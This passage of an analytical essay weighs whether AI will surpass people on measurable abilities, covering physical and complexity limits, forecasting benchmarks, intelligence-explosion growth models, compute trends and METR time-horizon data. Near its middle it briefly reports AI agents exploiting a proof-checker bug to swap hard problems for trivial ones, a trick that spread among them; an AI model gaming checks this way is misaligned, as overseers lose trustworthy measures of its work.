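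Genewein and colleagues list other physical limits on any superintelligence, including Bremermann's limit on the speed of computation, which is roughly 10⁵⁰ bits a second for each kilogram of matter. For a brain of about 1.4 kilograms, that limit is more than 30 orders of magnitude above either estimate of what the brain does.

The speed of light limits machines that are spread over large distances, because signals take time to travel between their parts. People face the same limit over much shorter distances, because nerve signals are slower. A fast nerve signal takes about a fiftieth of a second to travel two metres, the height of a tall person. A signal in optical fibre covers about 4,000 kilometres in that time, so it can cross a machine the width of a continent about as quickly as a nerve signal can travel the length of a tall person's body.

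So physics leaves a great deal of room for more computing. That doesn't mean there is as much room for more ability, because nobody knows how much ability each extra unit of computing adds. Those gains could shrink to almost nothing long before computing reaches any of these limits.

### The pace of experiments

Kelly uses the word "thinkism" for the belief that only a lack of thinking power holds back progress. He thinks no intelligence could work out how the human body ages by reading all the existing papers, because the necessary data won't exist until somebody runs the experiments. Genewein and colleagues similarly argue that experiments on weather, living things or economies can't run faster than the processes they study, unless a simulation is precise enough to replace the experiments. Greater intelligence would not shorten a trial that has to follow patients for ten years.

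Slow experiments do seem to limit machines, but they limit human scientists too, and machines could choose better experiments and run more of them at once. Slow experiments can therefore delay when machines pass people, but they don't keep people ahead for good. That delay matters a lot for any forecast with a deadline, and its length is disputed. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, argues against the idea of strict "speed limits" on AI progress in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*.

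Genewein and colleagues add that these general limits rarely settle whether a particular feat, such as curing ageing, is possible.

### Problems too large to search

Suppose a host is choosing party guests under rules such as "invite Ann, or leave out Bob, or invite Carol". Each rule names three conditions, and at least one of them must hold. Computer scientists call the problem of whether any guest list satisfies every rule 3-SAT.

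The obvious method is to try every list, but each extra guest doubles the number of lists. A person who checks one list a second can handle 16 possible guests in a day. A machine that checks 10¹⁵ lists a second can handle 66. The machine still far outperforms the person, but being a quadrillion times as fast lets it handle only 50 more guests.

Cleverer methods exist, and the main open question about them is whether P equals NP. P is the class of problems a program can solve in a number of steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size, such as its cube. NP is the class of problems for which a program can *check* a proposed solution that quickly. A host can quickly check a finished guest list against the rules, so 3-SAT is in NP, but nobody knows whether it is also in P.

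In *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (Computational Complexity, 2026), the computer scientist Lance Fortnow gives another example, finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another. Either this problem, 3-SAT and tens of thousands of others all have fast solutions, or none of them does. The question was still open on 3 December 2026. Fortnow believes that P and NP differ, and doesn't expect to see a proof in his lifetime "by man or machine".

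This kind of hardness is a worst-case property. If 3-SAT is hard, then every program is slow on *some* inputs, but those may never come up in practice. Other inputs can be easy, such as a party with many guests and few rules. Fortnow points out that P and NP could differ while existing programs work well on the problems people care about. A machine also rarely needs the best possible solution to beat a person, because the person probably won't find it either.

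The Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH) makes a more specific assumption about 3-SAT. Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed it in 1999, and many proofs that other problems are hard start from it. In October 2026 AI systems at two companies refuted it. OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* announced one refutation on 26 October. The other is Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), whose core algorithm an internal model had found on 16 October with no human input. With *n* for the number of guests, and leaving out factors that hardly matter, the hypothesis and OpenAI's result are:

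```
ETH:      every method needs at least 2^(c·n) steps, for some fixed c > 0
OpenAI:   2^(C · n · log log n / √(log n)) steps are enough
```

As *n* grows, the fraction in the second exponent shrinks towards zero, so it eventually drops below any fixed *c*. Fortnow explains in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that a stronger version of the hypothesis is also false. Hardness results that relied on either version lose that support, though they may still be true.

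The refutation has no practical effect yet. Stefan Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated from OpenAI's paper that the algorithm just tries every possibility until the input reaches 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses. That number has 39,457 digits, and no computer could store such an input. Fortnow predicts in *Another Step Towards Optiland* (Computational Complexity, 2026) that no version of the algorithm will ever beat the method that practical 3-SAT programs already use.

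Experts had wrongly assumed a limit for 27 years, which is a reason to distrust limits that rest on conjecture. But AI has also confirmed a limit. The determinant of a table of numbers with rows *a*, *b* and *c*, *d* is *ad* − *bc*, and its permanent is *ad* + *bc*. For larger tables, too, the two differ only in their plus and minus signs. There is a fast way to compute the determinant, but in the 1970s Leslie Valiant conjectured that there is no fast way to compute the permanent using only addition and multiplication.

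Anthropic's AI proved this on 23 November 2026, and OpenAI released a proof later the same day. According to Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), the number of steps must grow faster than any fixed power of the table's size. Fortnow adds that the result doesn't settle P versus NP, because ordinary programs may be more powerful than chains of additions and multiplications.

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) writes in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* that his confidence that P and NP differ fell from 97 to 95 per cent after the refutation of ETH, and that the result on permanents raised it to 96.

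These limits give people no advantage over machines. If the brain is a physical computer, hard problems are as hard for it as for any other computer, and nobody has found a person who can solve the worst cases of 3-SAT quickly.

### Chance

On some tests, the best people may already be close to the best performance possible, and forecasting is the clearest candidate. Researchers often grade forecasts with the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the probability a forecaster gave and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better.

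Suppose that every event on a test has a true probability of 70 per cent. A perfect forecaster gives 0.7 each time and can expect to score

```
0.7 × (0.7 − 1)² + 0.3 × (0.7 − 0)²  =  0.063 + 0.147  =  0.21
```

An error of *e* in the probability adds *e*² to the expected score. A person who says 80 per cent every time is off by 0.1 and so scores about 0.22. No machine can beat that person by more than 0.01 on average. Even a perfect machine would need about 340 questions for its expected lead to reach twice the standard error, a common threshold for ruling out luck.

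But a score of 0.21 is still better than 0.22. A low ceiling makes the machine's lead small, but only a person who was already perfect could tie with it. A small lead can also be worth a lot of money. Suppose a betting market prices these events at 60 per cent, an error of the same size. A trader who knows the true figure and stakes a quarter of her money each time would typically multiply it 100,000-fold in about 530 bets, ignoring fees and any effect of her bets on the price.

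The ceiling also depends on what the forecaster knows. If half of the "70 per cent" events really have a 95 per cent chance and the other half 45 per cent, someone who can tell the two groups apart can get the score down to about 0.15. Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* contrasts sports matches with the question of whether AI will take most human jobs by 2050. Much of a match is chance, whereas someone who understood AI and economics well enough might know almost everything relevant to the jobs question.

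### The low-ceiling claim about forecasting and persuasion

In *AI as Normal Technology*, slides based on work with his fellow computer scientist Sayash Kapoor, Arvind Narayanan argues that most tasks are unlike chess, where machines outperform people by calculating further ahead. In many other tasks, performance is limited by chance or by knowledge that nobody has yet, and faster calculation removes neither limit.

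Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. Their comparison includes teams of people using simple automated tools, which makes human performance harder to exceed.

Early results on forecasting fit the prediction. *Foresight Arena* (2026) collects published Brier scores, where lower is better, from ForecastBench, a benchmark of questions about future events. Superforecasters, people with outstanding forecasting records, scored 0.096 and the general public scored 0.121. The best language model scored 0.136 on its own and 0.122 when it could see a crowd's predictions. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026) reviews later work and reports that, in studies from 2025, the gap between models and superforecasters had narrowed but not closed.

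Superforecasters did better than the public by 0.025, so the public was not at the ceiling. We can't tell from the scores alone how close the superforecasters were to it, because a perfect forecaster might have scored 0.09 or 0.03 on the same questions.

The 2026 football World Cup provided a cleaner test, because no model could have read the results in advance. *FIFA World Cup 2026 as a Contamination-Free Benchmark for LLM Forecasting Agents* (2026) had four leading models search the web before each of the 104 matches, give probabilities for a win, draw or loss, and place an imaginary $100 bet. All four rated the same outcome most likely in 92 per cent of matches, and none had a better Brier score than the betting market. Their returns on the bets ranged from a loss of 18 per cent to a gain of 10 per cent.

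The low-ceiling view predicts roughly this pattern for football. But the models could also agree because they read the same web pages, and the betting market is very hard to beat. *Foresight Arena* estimates that any forecaster could beat a busy prediction market by only about 0.01 to 0.03.

Newer systems built for forecasting may be better. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* reports a test of two of them on one question. FutureSearch's system gave a probability of 7 per cent, after five minutes and $8 of computing, and Preseen's gave 8.8 per cent. A human superforecaster said 5 to 10 per cent, depending on how one reads the question. Agreement on a single question proves little, especially when the answer won't be known until 2040. Preseen also claims to have multiplied its seed money 100,000-fold on the prediction market Kalshi. If so, it has had a real edge over other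 traders, though the betting example shows that the edge could be small.

*AI is Not Normal Technology* lists the claims about forecasting and persuasion among those that events have disproved or soon will. A Harvard Kennedy School event page, *how should policymakers use forecasting*, mentions that AI may soon outperform the best superforecasters. Based on the scores above, I consider the claim about forecasting undecided.

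When a machine catches up with the best people, its performance does not show at first whether it is about to surpass them or has reached a limit that applies to both.

Persuasion is different because no formula gives its upper limit. If a skilled fundraiser gets 10 of 100 strangers to donate, nobody knows how many of the other 90 anyone could persuade. The most that any appeal could achieve might be 12 donors, or it might be 60. Unlike a fundraiser, a machine can look for the limit by trying a million versions of an appeal and keeping the best. There is also less reason to think that people are near the limit in persuasion than in football, where luck decides many matches.

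### No design is best at everything

Kelly's main argument is that every mind faces trade-offs among its abilities. He holds that minds have many separate strengths, so they can't be ranked on a single ladder that machines climb past people. A squirrel can remember where it hid several thousand acorns, which no person could do, yet that doesn't put squirrels above people. Kelly applies an engineer's maxim to these strengths: "You cannot optimize every dimension." A mind that tries to do everything will do each thing worse than a specialist, much as a Swiss army knife cuts bread worse than a bread knife.

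If Kelly is right, it is doubtful that one machine will beat people on every measure. His argument doesn't undermine the weaker claim that, for each measure, some machine will beat people. He concedes that machines as a class can already beat an individual's physical achievements, such as running speed, lifting and precision cutting, but he objects that no single machine beats an average person at everything that person does.

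The best human performances also come from different individuals. The best sprinter, the best surgeon and the best violinist are three people, and none of them could win at all three. If people can send a different champion to each event, it would be odd to limit machines to one. Kelly's argument would have real force, however, if the rules allowed only one robot body of limited size, because carrying a specialized tool for each task adds weight.

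Even for a single machine, trade-offs only matter once a design is as good as it can be. Until then, engineers can improve several things at once. A modern laptop is faster, lighter and cheaper than an office computer from 1980 and has more memory. No single design can reach the maximum on every dimension, but a machine doesn't need to do that to beat people.

Kelly also doubts that human thought can be copied in silicon. In theory any computer can imitate any other, but only with unlimited time and memory. He argues that very different hardware can't run the same kind of thinking at the same speed, so a truly humanlike mind would need something close to brain tissue, which would cost more to make than having a child. This may count against brain emulation, but it has less force against machines that reach the same answers by other means, as chess programs do, and Kelly expects many of those.

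### Tests that only people can pass

A robot might cover 100 metres faster than any sprinter, but it can't win a race restricted to humans, be somebody's human friend, or be the oldest woman in France. More computing won't change this, because only humans can meet these descriptions by definition. The claim therefore excludes such tests.

Each of them has measurable parts. For example, researchers could test whether a friend remembers what you said last month, answers at three in the morning, or lowers your score on a standard loneliness questionnaire. A machine might do better than a person on all of these tests, but it still wouldn't be a human friend, and that may matter more to you than all of them combined.

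Tests that machines can enter but whose scores depend on who entered are a trickier case. The simplest example gives one point to humans and none to anybody else. It is repeatable and has a scoring rule, but a machine will always lose. Such a test would make the claim fail for a trivial reason, so we must also require that equal performances get equal scores. For poems, judges can meet this condition by reading the entries without the authors' names.

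Blind comparison doesn't always work, because some results depend on knowing whether a person or a machine is involved. For example, a frightened patient may calm down before an operation partly because she knows a person is sitting with her. A machine that said and did the same things could then score lower on how much it calmed her, and better engineering wouldn't close the gap unless the machine deceived her. Whether this counts as a human ability is a matter of definition. But patients' attitudes can change, and if they did, a machine could catch up on this measure without getting any better at comforting people.

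## Models of growth that runs away, continues or levels off

Physics allows machines far above the human level on many measures, but we can't tell from physics how fast they will get there or whether progress will fade on the way. Economists and forecasters study those questions with equations in which a single number, *A*, stands for how good the AI is. Nobody has a scale with equal units for overall capability, so in many of these models *A* stands for something narrower, such as how much AI work a given set of computers can do.

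### When AI does the research

The economist Charles Jones proposed the usual starting point in 1995, as a theory of technological progress in general. The philosopher Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, writes it as

```
dA/dt = δ · L^λ · A^(1−β)
```

The left side is the speed at which *A* rises. *L* is the number of researchers, and δ is how productive each one is. The exponent λ allows for duplicated work. If λ is 0.5, four times as many researchers make progress only twice as fast. The exponent β describes how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 1, each doubling of *A* halves the percentage growth that the same researchers achieve.

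There is good evidence that ideas get harder to find. According to Genewein and colleagues, the economist Nicholas Bloom and three co-authors estimated in 2020 that keeping up Moore's law, the steady exponential improvement of computer chips, takes about 18 times as many researchers as in the 1970s. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) mentions the same pattern in agriculture and drug development. As ideas get harder to find, growth slows if the number of researchers stays fixed.

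AI could change this by supplying the researchers. Suppose AI does all the research on a fixed stock of computers, *C*. When the software becomes twice as efficient, the same computers can run twice as many AI researchers, so *L* = *C* · *A*. Putting this into the equation, and collecting the constants into *c*, gives

```
dA/dt             =  c · A^(1 + λ − β)
growth rate of A  =  c · A^(λ − β)
```

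Now it matters which exponent is larger. If λ is larger, the extra researchers more than make up for the harder ideas, and growth speeds up. If the two are equal, *A* grows exponentially. If β is larger, growth slows. Here is an example of each, in which the first doubling always takes one year:

| *A*, as a multiple of its starting level | Speeding up (λ = 1, β = 0.5) | Exponential (λ = 1, β = 1) | Slowing (λ = 0.5, β = 1) |
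|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 year | 1 year | 1 year |
| 4 | 1.7 years | 2 years | 2.4 years |
| 32 | 2.8 years | 5 years | 11 years |
| 1,024 | 3.3 years | 10 years | 75 years |
| 1,048,576 | 3.4 years | 20 years | 2,470 years |

When growth speeds up in this example, each doubling takes about 71 per cent as long as the one before. The doublings take 1 year, 0.71 years, 0.5 years, 0.35 years and so on. Their total never exceeds 3.42 years, so in the formula *A* reaches infinity at a finite date, a pattern called hyperbolic growth. When growth slows, each doubling takes 41 per cent longer than the last, but *A* never stops rising.

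If the best people scored 1,024 on this scale, machines would pass them after about 3, 10 or 75 years. A slowdown of this kind could easily make a forecast with a date wrong, but it doesn't count against the claim that machines will pass people eventually.

### Estimates for AI research

Chan and colleagues divide λ by β to get *r*, and growth speeds up when *r* is above 1. They cite central estimates of *r* between 1.2 and 1.9 for three areas of AI research, which Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill derived from historical data. On average λ is 1.40 and β is 1.01, so each doubling takes about 76 per cent as long as the last. If the first takes 4.5 months, progress is ten times as fast after about 17 months, and the formula reaches infinity about two months later. Chan and colleagues regard that as impossible, because some problems have to be solved in sequence and hardware speed is limited.

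The estimates are uncertain. In two of the three areas, the 90 per cent interval for *r* extends well below 1, to 0.73 and 0.38. The average λ of 1.40 is also suspiciously high. It implies that twice as many researchers make progress 2.6 times as fast, but duplicated work should keep λ at 1 or below. Computing power grew rapidly over the same years, and Chan and colleagues warn that some of the gains attributed to software research may have come from more computing. If λ were 1 and β stayed at 1.01, growth would be almost exactly exponential.

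Errors could also go in the other direction. Most estimates leave out improvements that developers make after a model's main training run. And if no number of mediocre researchers can replace one genius, smarter AI adds more than the formula accounts for.

Extra researchers also help only if they can work at the same time. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, imagines engineers trying to double a robot factory's productivity. No number of today's engineers could do it in ten minutes, because they have to find, install and test improvements over several rounds. If the tools for dividing and coordinating research improve as fast as the number of AI researchers grows, the usual result holds. If the tools improve more slowly than that, but faster than technology as a whole, an explosion still happens but takes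 longer. If they improve even more slowly, automation may raise the growth rate without making it climb indefinitely. Researchers have barely begun to measure which case applies.

### Thorstad's case against runaway growth

The philosopher David Thorstad argues that sustained hyperbolic growth is a strong assumption with too little support. According to the Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of his paper *Against the Singularity Hypothesis*, the remaining ideas are harder to find, and AI depends on search, computation, storage and other components, any of which can hold back the rest if it is difficult to speed up. Resources and physics also limit growth, and another *Summary* of the paper mentions the soaring price of chip factories and transistors only about ten atoms across. According to the Global Priorities Institute, Thorstad also objects that Chalmers's argument for an intelligence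 explosion conflates intelligence with the ability to design things.

Growth can accelerate even when ideas get harder to find. In the example from Chan and colleagues, β is just above 1, so ideas quickly get harder to find, but growth still speeds up because the AI workforce grows faster than the difficulty does.

Bottlenecks are a better objection. Suppose people do a tenth of the work in each round of research, measured by time. If AI makes the other nine tenths instantaneous, each round becomes ten times as fast, but further improvements in AI don't speed it up until AI takes over the last tenth. Chan and colleagues point to a model in which an explosion happens despite such bottlenecks if automation of the remaining tasks advances fast enough. But they have no data on which tasks will be hard to automate.

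*What remains of the singularity hypothesis?* argues that the most extreme scenarios are highly improbable, but that self-improvement could still bring important changes in a short time. I find this middle position more convincing than either extreme. The hypothesis Thorstad criticizes is also much more ambitious than the claim about measurable abilities, because it concerns machines orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average person.

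### How short a round of improvement can get

The equations so far treat improvement as continuous, as if every small gain immediately helped to produce the next. In practice AI improves in rounds. A company trains a model, uses it to help design a better one, and trains that. Ord calls the length of a round the generation time, and shows that *A* can reach infinity at a finite date only if this time shrinks towards zero. If every round takes at least some minimum time, only finitely many rounds can happen before any given date. Each round adds a finite amount to *A*, so *A* stays finite however large those amounts are.

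In 1985, Ray Solomonoff, an early AI researcher, gave a simple example in which AIs doing research double the speed of computer chips in two years. Since the AIs run on those chips, they then work twice as fast and need only one year for the next doubling, then six months, and so on. The times add up to four years, after which the speed would be infinite.

If no round can take less than three months, which is about how long a large training run can take today, the chips are 32 times as fast after four years as at the start. From then on, their speed grows exponentially, at a steady 16-fold a year.

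Ord's exact condition is that the generation times must add up to a finite total and *A* must rise without bound over the rounds. Rounds of 1, 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 of a year and so on satisfy the condition on time, but rounds of 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on don't, because their total grows without limit. Growth can therefore keep speeding up without being hyperbolic. For example, if *A* grows by 10 per cent in one month, 20 per cent in the next, 30 per cent in the month after and so on, it never reaches infinity.

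Ord finds it plausible that AI would go through several phases. Growth would start out exponential at the speed of human research, accelerate as AI shortens each round of improvement, settle into a faster exponential once the rounds can't get any shorter, and later level off. Ord also warns that measurements over a limited period can't show whether an explosion is under way, because that depends on the whole future course of the curve. Progress could be fast even if growth never runs to infinity, since a constant tenfold speed-up is enough to fit a decade of progress into each year.

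If *A* measures only efficiency, AI might not beat people at everything even if *A* became infinite. Much recent progress has come from training AI on tasks whose answers a program can check. Ord suggests that performance on other tasks may plateau, however much computing power is available.

### Ceilings above and below the human level

A curve levels off if something holds it back more and more as it rises. Ord uses the logistic equation as the standard example:

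```
dA/dt = kA − kA²/K
```

*K* is the ceiling. When *A* is a hundredth of *K*, the second term removes one per cent of the growth, so the curve looks exponential. When *A* reaches half of *K*, the term removes half of the growth. This is the inflection point, after which the curve flattens out towards *K*.

Suppose that *A* starts at 1 and at first doubles every year, and that the best people stand at 800. If *K* is 1,000, the curve reaches its inflection point after about ten years but still passes the best people after twelve. An exponential curve would pass them after about nine and a half years, a little over two years sooner. If *K* is 700, the curve levels off below 800 and never passes them.

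The long-run outcome depends on whether *K* lies above the human level, and we can learn almost nothing about that from early data. After five years, *A* is 31.0 with the higher ceiling and 30.6 with the lower one, while an exponential curve would be at 32. Tests of AI are nowhere near precise enough to tell these apart. A bend in the curve becomes good evidence for the sceptic only when the curve is visibly flattening out below the human level.

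The ceiling can also rise. Ord distinguishes limits on intelligence itself from the limits of silicon chips, neural networks or the available training data. If silicon chips set the limit, *K* holds only until somebody builds a better kind of computer. A long series of S-shaped curves, each starting from a higher level, can look like one exponential over a long period.

### Effective compute

Effective compute is computing power adjusted for better algorithms, which get more from the same hardware. Genewein and colleagues estimate its growth by multiplying three yearly factors:

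```
1.5 (computing per dollar) × 2.5 (spending) × 3 (algorithms) = 11.25
```

They round this down to tenfold a year, which would mean a factor of ten billion over a decade.

The hardware factor has kept growing. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), AI chip performance per dollar has grown 49% a year since 2023.

Spending is harder to estimate. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown 2.5-fold a year since 2024, but that includes the improvement in chips. Dividing by 1.49 to remove that improvement leaves only about 1.7 for spending. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that capital spending by the largest cloud companies has quadrupled since the release of GPT-4 in March 2023, which is about 1.5-fold a year. The leading AI companies are increasing their spending faster. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that computing costs are growing fourfold a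 year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI. So Genewein and colleagues' figure of 2.5 for spending looks too high for the industry and too low for the leading companies. Epoch AI estimates that total computing capacity, which combines hardware and spending, has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, but only 2.6-fold in the latest year. Genewein and colleagues' figures imply 3.75-fold.

Algorithms are the most uncertain factor. An article in Epoch AI's newsletter gives a best guess of about 10-fold a year for algorithmic progress, instead of 3-fold, with an 80 per cent interval from 2-fold to 50-fold. Combined with capacity growth of 2.6-fold a year, that means effective compute is growing about 26-fold a year, with a range of 5-fold to 130-fold. Tenfold growth is well within this wide range.

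Multiplying the factors also assumes that they are independent, which they may not be. Earlier research had put the gain in the efficiency of training between 2012 and 2023 at 22,000-fold. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, could account for less than a hundredfold of it in small training runs, and found that much of the rest depends on scale. The modern transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, needs about a sixth as much computing as an older type in a run of 10¹⁵ operations, but only 1/26 as much in a run 30 times as large. If spending on computers stalled, progress in software might therefore slow too. This is also a reason to doubt that progress in software could explode on a fixed stock of computers. Gains from better training data may be less affected, and they seem to account for much of the recent progress.

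Genewein and colleagues leave open whether each tenfold increase in effective compute would multiply capability by ten or only add a fixed amount to it.

### Four pathways and seven frictions

Genewein and colleagues describe four pathways from AGI to ASI, which could run in parallel. Developers can keep scaling up computing, models and data. They can discover a new paradigm, such as a completely different kind of network, though nobody can forecast when. Many AGIs can work together, like the staff of a company or the traders in a market. Finally, AI can improve AI by writing better code, producing data and tools for its successors, or dividing the work among specialists.

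Large groups of AGIs should do well at research and engineering, where people already divide up the work. A larger group helps less with playing the violin, since a thousand average players together can't match one great soloist.

Genewein and colleagues list seven frictions that could slow progress along these pathways, including the following four. Developers may run out of good training data, perhaps this decade, although they can generate more with simulations and with AI that learns from its own attempts. There may not be enough money, energy and chips for further scaling, unless revenue from AI pays for it. Neural networks may turn out to be the wrong basis for AGI. Governments or the public may deliberately slow AI down.

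Bloom and his colleagues found that research has been getting harder, and it may continue to. The human effort behind Moore's law grew 18-fold over roughly half a century. Genewein and colleagues reply that a company could run about 20 times as many AI researchers within hours by taking computers off other work, or wait a little over a year for effective compute to grow 18-fold if spending keeps rising. At constant spending, their annual growth factors of 1.5 and 3 imply a wait of about two years.

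Another friction is what they call the abstraction barrier. Today's models learn from concepts that people have already formed, and may be unable to form new ones. A model trained on as much text as today's models, but all of it from before Newton, would probably not arrive at general relativity. If this barrier is real, it could keep machines below the best human scientists, but it would do much less to keep them below people on tests that use familiar concepts, such as most examinations.

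Finally, developers need a way to tell whether a new system is better than the last, which is difficult once it outperforms the people judging it. This difficulty should be smaller for measurable abilities, because every measure has a scoring rule, but a system can raise its score without getting better at the task. In one case study, a group of AI agents was working on hard mathematical conjectures when one agent found a bug in the automatic proof checker that let it replace a problem with a trivial one. The trick spread quickly through the group.

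### Robots that build robots

If robots do the work of manufacturing robots, they form a feedback loop of their own, and some forecasters call a fast version of it an industrial explosion. Let *R* be the number of robots, *b* the number of new robots that each one helps to make in a year, and *d* the fraction that wear out:

```
dR/dt          =  (b − d) · R
doubling time  =  0.693 / (b − d)  years
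```

If *b* is 0.8 and *d* is 0.1, the stock doubles about once a year, and a million robots become a billion in ten years. This growth is exponential, but it becomes faster than exponential if the robots also get better at building robots, so that *b* rises with *R*.

The time it takes to build factories limits the effect of a higher *b*. Suppose each factory makes enough machinery to equip one new factory a year. If new factories could open at once, their number would double in about eight months. According to Epoch AI, a data centre that draws a gigawatt takes about two years to build. If a factory takes as long, the doubling time becomes 20 months. Making every factory ten times as productive would then cut the doubling time by less than a factor of three, to just under eight months.

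Energy also limits growth. A billion robots that each draw 500 watts around the clock would use about a seventh of the world's present electricity supply. Three more doublings would take more than all of it, so the supply of electricity would have to grow along with the number of robots. So would supplies of copper, magnets, motors and chips, and the scarcest of these would limit how fast the number of robots could grow. New mines often take ten years or more to open. Ord estimates that designing a successor to the machines that print the most advanced chips takes decades, though Chan and colleagues note that AI might speed up robotics enough to automate chip production.

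Building more robots doesn't by itself make them more skilled. A billion clumsy robots are no better than one at buttoning a child's coat, although they can collect far more experience to learn from, and mass production makes each of them cheaper. Robots' skills could also keep improving even if a lack of copper or electricity made their number level off, and it would take only one robot to beat the best surgeon on a test of surgery.

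## What the measured trends in AI capability show

The growth models don't establish which curve AI is on. To find out, researchers have tested successive AI models on the same tasks. The best-known results come from METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research), a nonprofit. Its chart shows each leading model's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human, that the model has a 50% chance of completing. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* quotes the AI Futures Project as calling this the best benchmark now available for extrapolating to very capable AI.

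### How METR estimates a time horizon

For *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), Kwa, West and colleagues started with 170 tasks, mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. A program scores every answer. One of the shortest tasks, picking the shell script out of four files, takes a person about three seconds. Looking up a simple fact on Wikipedia takes a minute, and fixing a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation takes nine. Speeding up a program that tests trading strategies takes eight hours, and the longest tasks take about 30.

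METR timed skilled professionals on most of these tasks. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times taken in successful attempts, so if one person needs an hour and another needs four, the task counts as two hours long. In the two sets that contain the longer tasks, people succeeded in only 286 of 558 attempts, so a 50 per cent success rate on those tasks is close to the human rate.

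The AI models then try the same tasks, and METR fits a logistic curve to each model's results:

```
P(success) = σ(β · (log h − log t))
```

Here *t* is the human time for the task, *h* is the model's horizon, and β is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the bracket is zero and the chance of success is one half. Kwa and colleagues found that the length at which models succeed 80 per cent of the time is roughly a fifth of the length at which they succeed 50 per cent of the time. That is enough to work out a typical curve. For a model with a one-hour horizon it looks like this:

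| Human time for the task | Chance of success |
|---|---|
| 2.4 minutes | 94% |
| 12 minutes | 80% |
| 1 hour | 50% |
| 5 hours | 20% |
| 25 hours | 6% |

These percentages are averages over many tasks. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that GPT-5 had a horizon of about two and a quarter hours. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The horizon measures how long tasks take people, and AI agents are typically several times faster on the tasks they complete.

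Finally, METR plots the horizons against the models' release dates on a logarithmic scale and draws a straight line through them:

```
log h          =  b₀ + b₁ · (release date)
doubling time  =  log 2 / b₁
```

A straight line on this scale means exponential growth. METR also tried a linear and a hyperbolic curve on its 2025 data, and both fitted much worse.

### The doubling times

In the 2025 paper, the best models had a horizon of around 50 minutes, and the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In January 2026 METR released a revised version, Time Horizon 1.1, with 228 tasks. These are its estimates of the doubling time in days, with confidence intervals where METR gives them:

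| Models released | Original tasks | Time Horizon 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| since 2019 | 195.8 (162 to 223) | 196.5 |
| since 2023 | 165.3 (129 to 211) | 130.8 (107 to 161) |
| since 2024 | 108.9 | 88.6 |

The horizon grows 3.6-fold in a year if it doubles every 196.5 days, 6.9-fold if it doubles every 130.8 days, and 17-fold if it doubles every 88.6 days. Progress seems to have sped up, but some of the difference comes from the choice of tasks. The estimated doubling time for models since 2023 fell from 165 to 131 days mainly because the revised tasks lowered the horizons of old models and raised those of new ones. The horizon of one version of GPT-4 fell by 57 per cent, while that of GPT-5 rose by 55 per cent. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty. The estimate for the whole period hardly changed, partly because METR reused its old estimates for models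 from before 2023.

*METR time horizons now 10x year* accepts the speedup but predicts that it will fade in 2026 or 2027. Its argument is about reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error on tasks with a checkable result. While this training used a small share of a company's computing, the company could expand it much faster than its total computing. Once the share is large, the training can't grow much faster than the total.

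In its update of 20 November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR added more open-ended tasks and tasks that take people far longer. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some capabilities were still improving exponentially, but the models were weaker at tasks that require judgment than at coding.

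*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes a separate METR report, from the same month, on Anthropic's internal progress. METR estimated that capabilities had advanced about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the year and a half before, with an interval from 1.3 to 3 times. It attributed most of the acceleration to AI doing AI research. METR measured capabilities with the Epoch Capabilities Index, so the estimate depends on units that Lewis has given reasons to distrust.

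### A curve that had already bent

Other researchers looked at METR's data and saw a possible slowdown. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, took the 15 models that had led the field at their release, from GPT-2 in February 2019 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025, and fitted a sigmoid:

```
h = γ · σ(δ₁ · (release date) + δ₂)
```

The best-fitting curve has a ceiling, γ, and an inflection point on 6 June 2025, eight months before Ge and colleagues published their paper. On this reading, growth had already stopped speeding up by the time the paper came out. Ge and colleagues also consider continued exponential growth plausible, but they wanted to show that forecasts of it are fragile.

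Their second model works out in detail how a series of S-shaped curves can look like one exponential. It divides ability into two parts:

```
h = γ₁ · b · (1 + γ₂ · r)
```

Base ability *b* comes from the size of the model, its training data and general fine-tuning. Reasoning ability *r* comes from training the model to work through a problem in steps before answering, which began with OpenAI's o1 models in late 2024. For models without this training, *r* is zero. Both follow sigmoids, whose growth slows after an inflection point. In the fitted model, base ability passed that point on 21 November 2024, and reasoning was due to pass its own on 6 June 2026. Growth in base ability therefore began to slow just as reasoning took over as the main source of progress. If reasoning also flattens, progress will stall unless somebody finds a third source of similar size.

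Ge and colleagues compared the curves by their mean squared error, which averages the squared gaps between each curve and the measured horizons:

| Curve | Mean squared error |
|---|---|
| Single sigmoid | 27 |
| Two parts, both sigmoids | 204 |
| METR's exponential | 340 |
| Two parts, both flexible splines | 512 |
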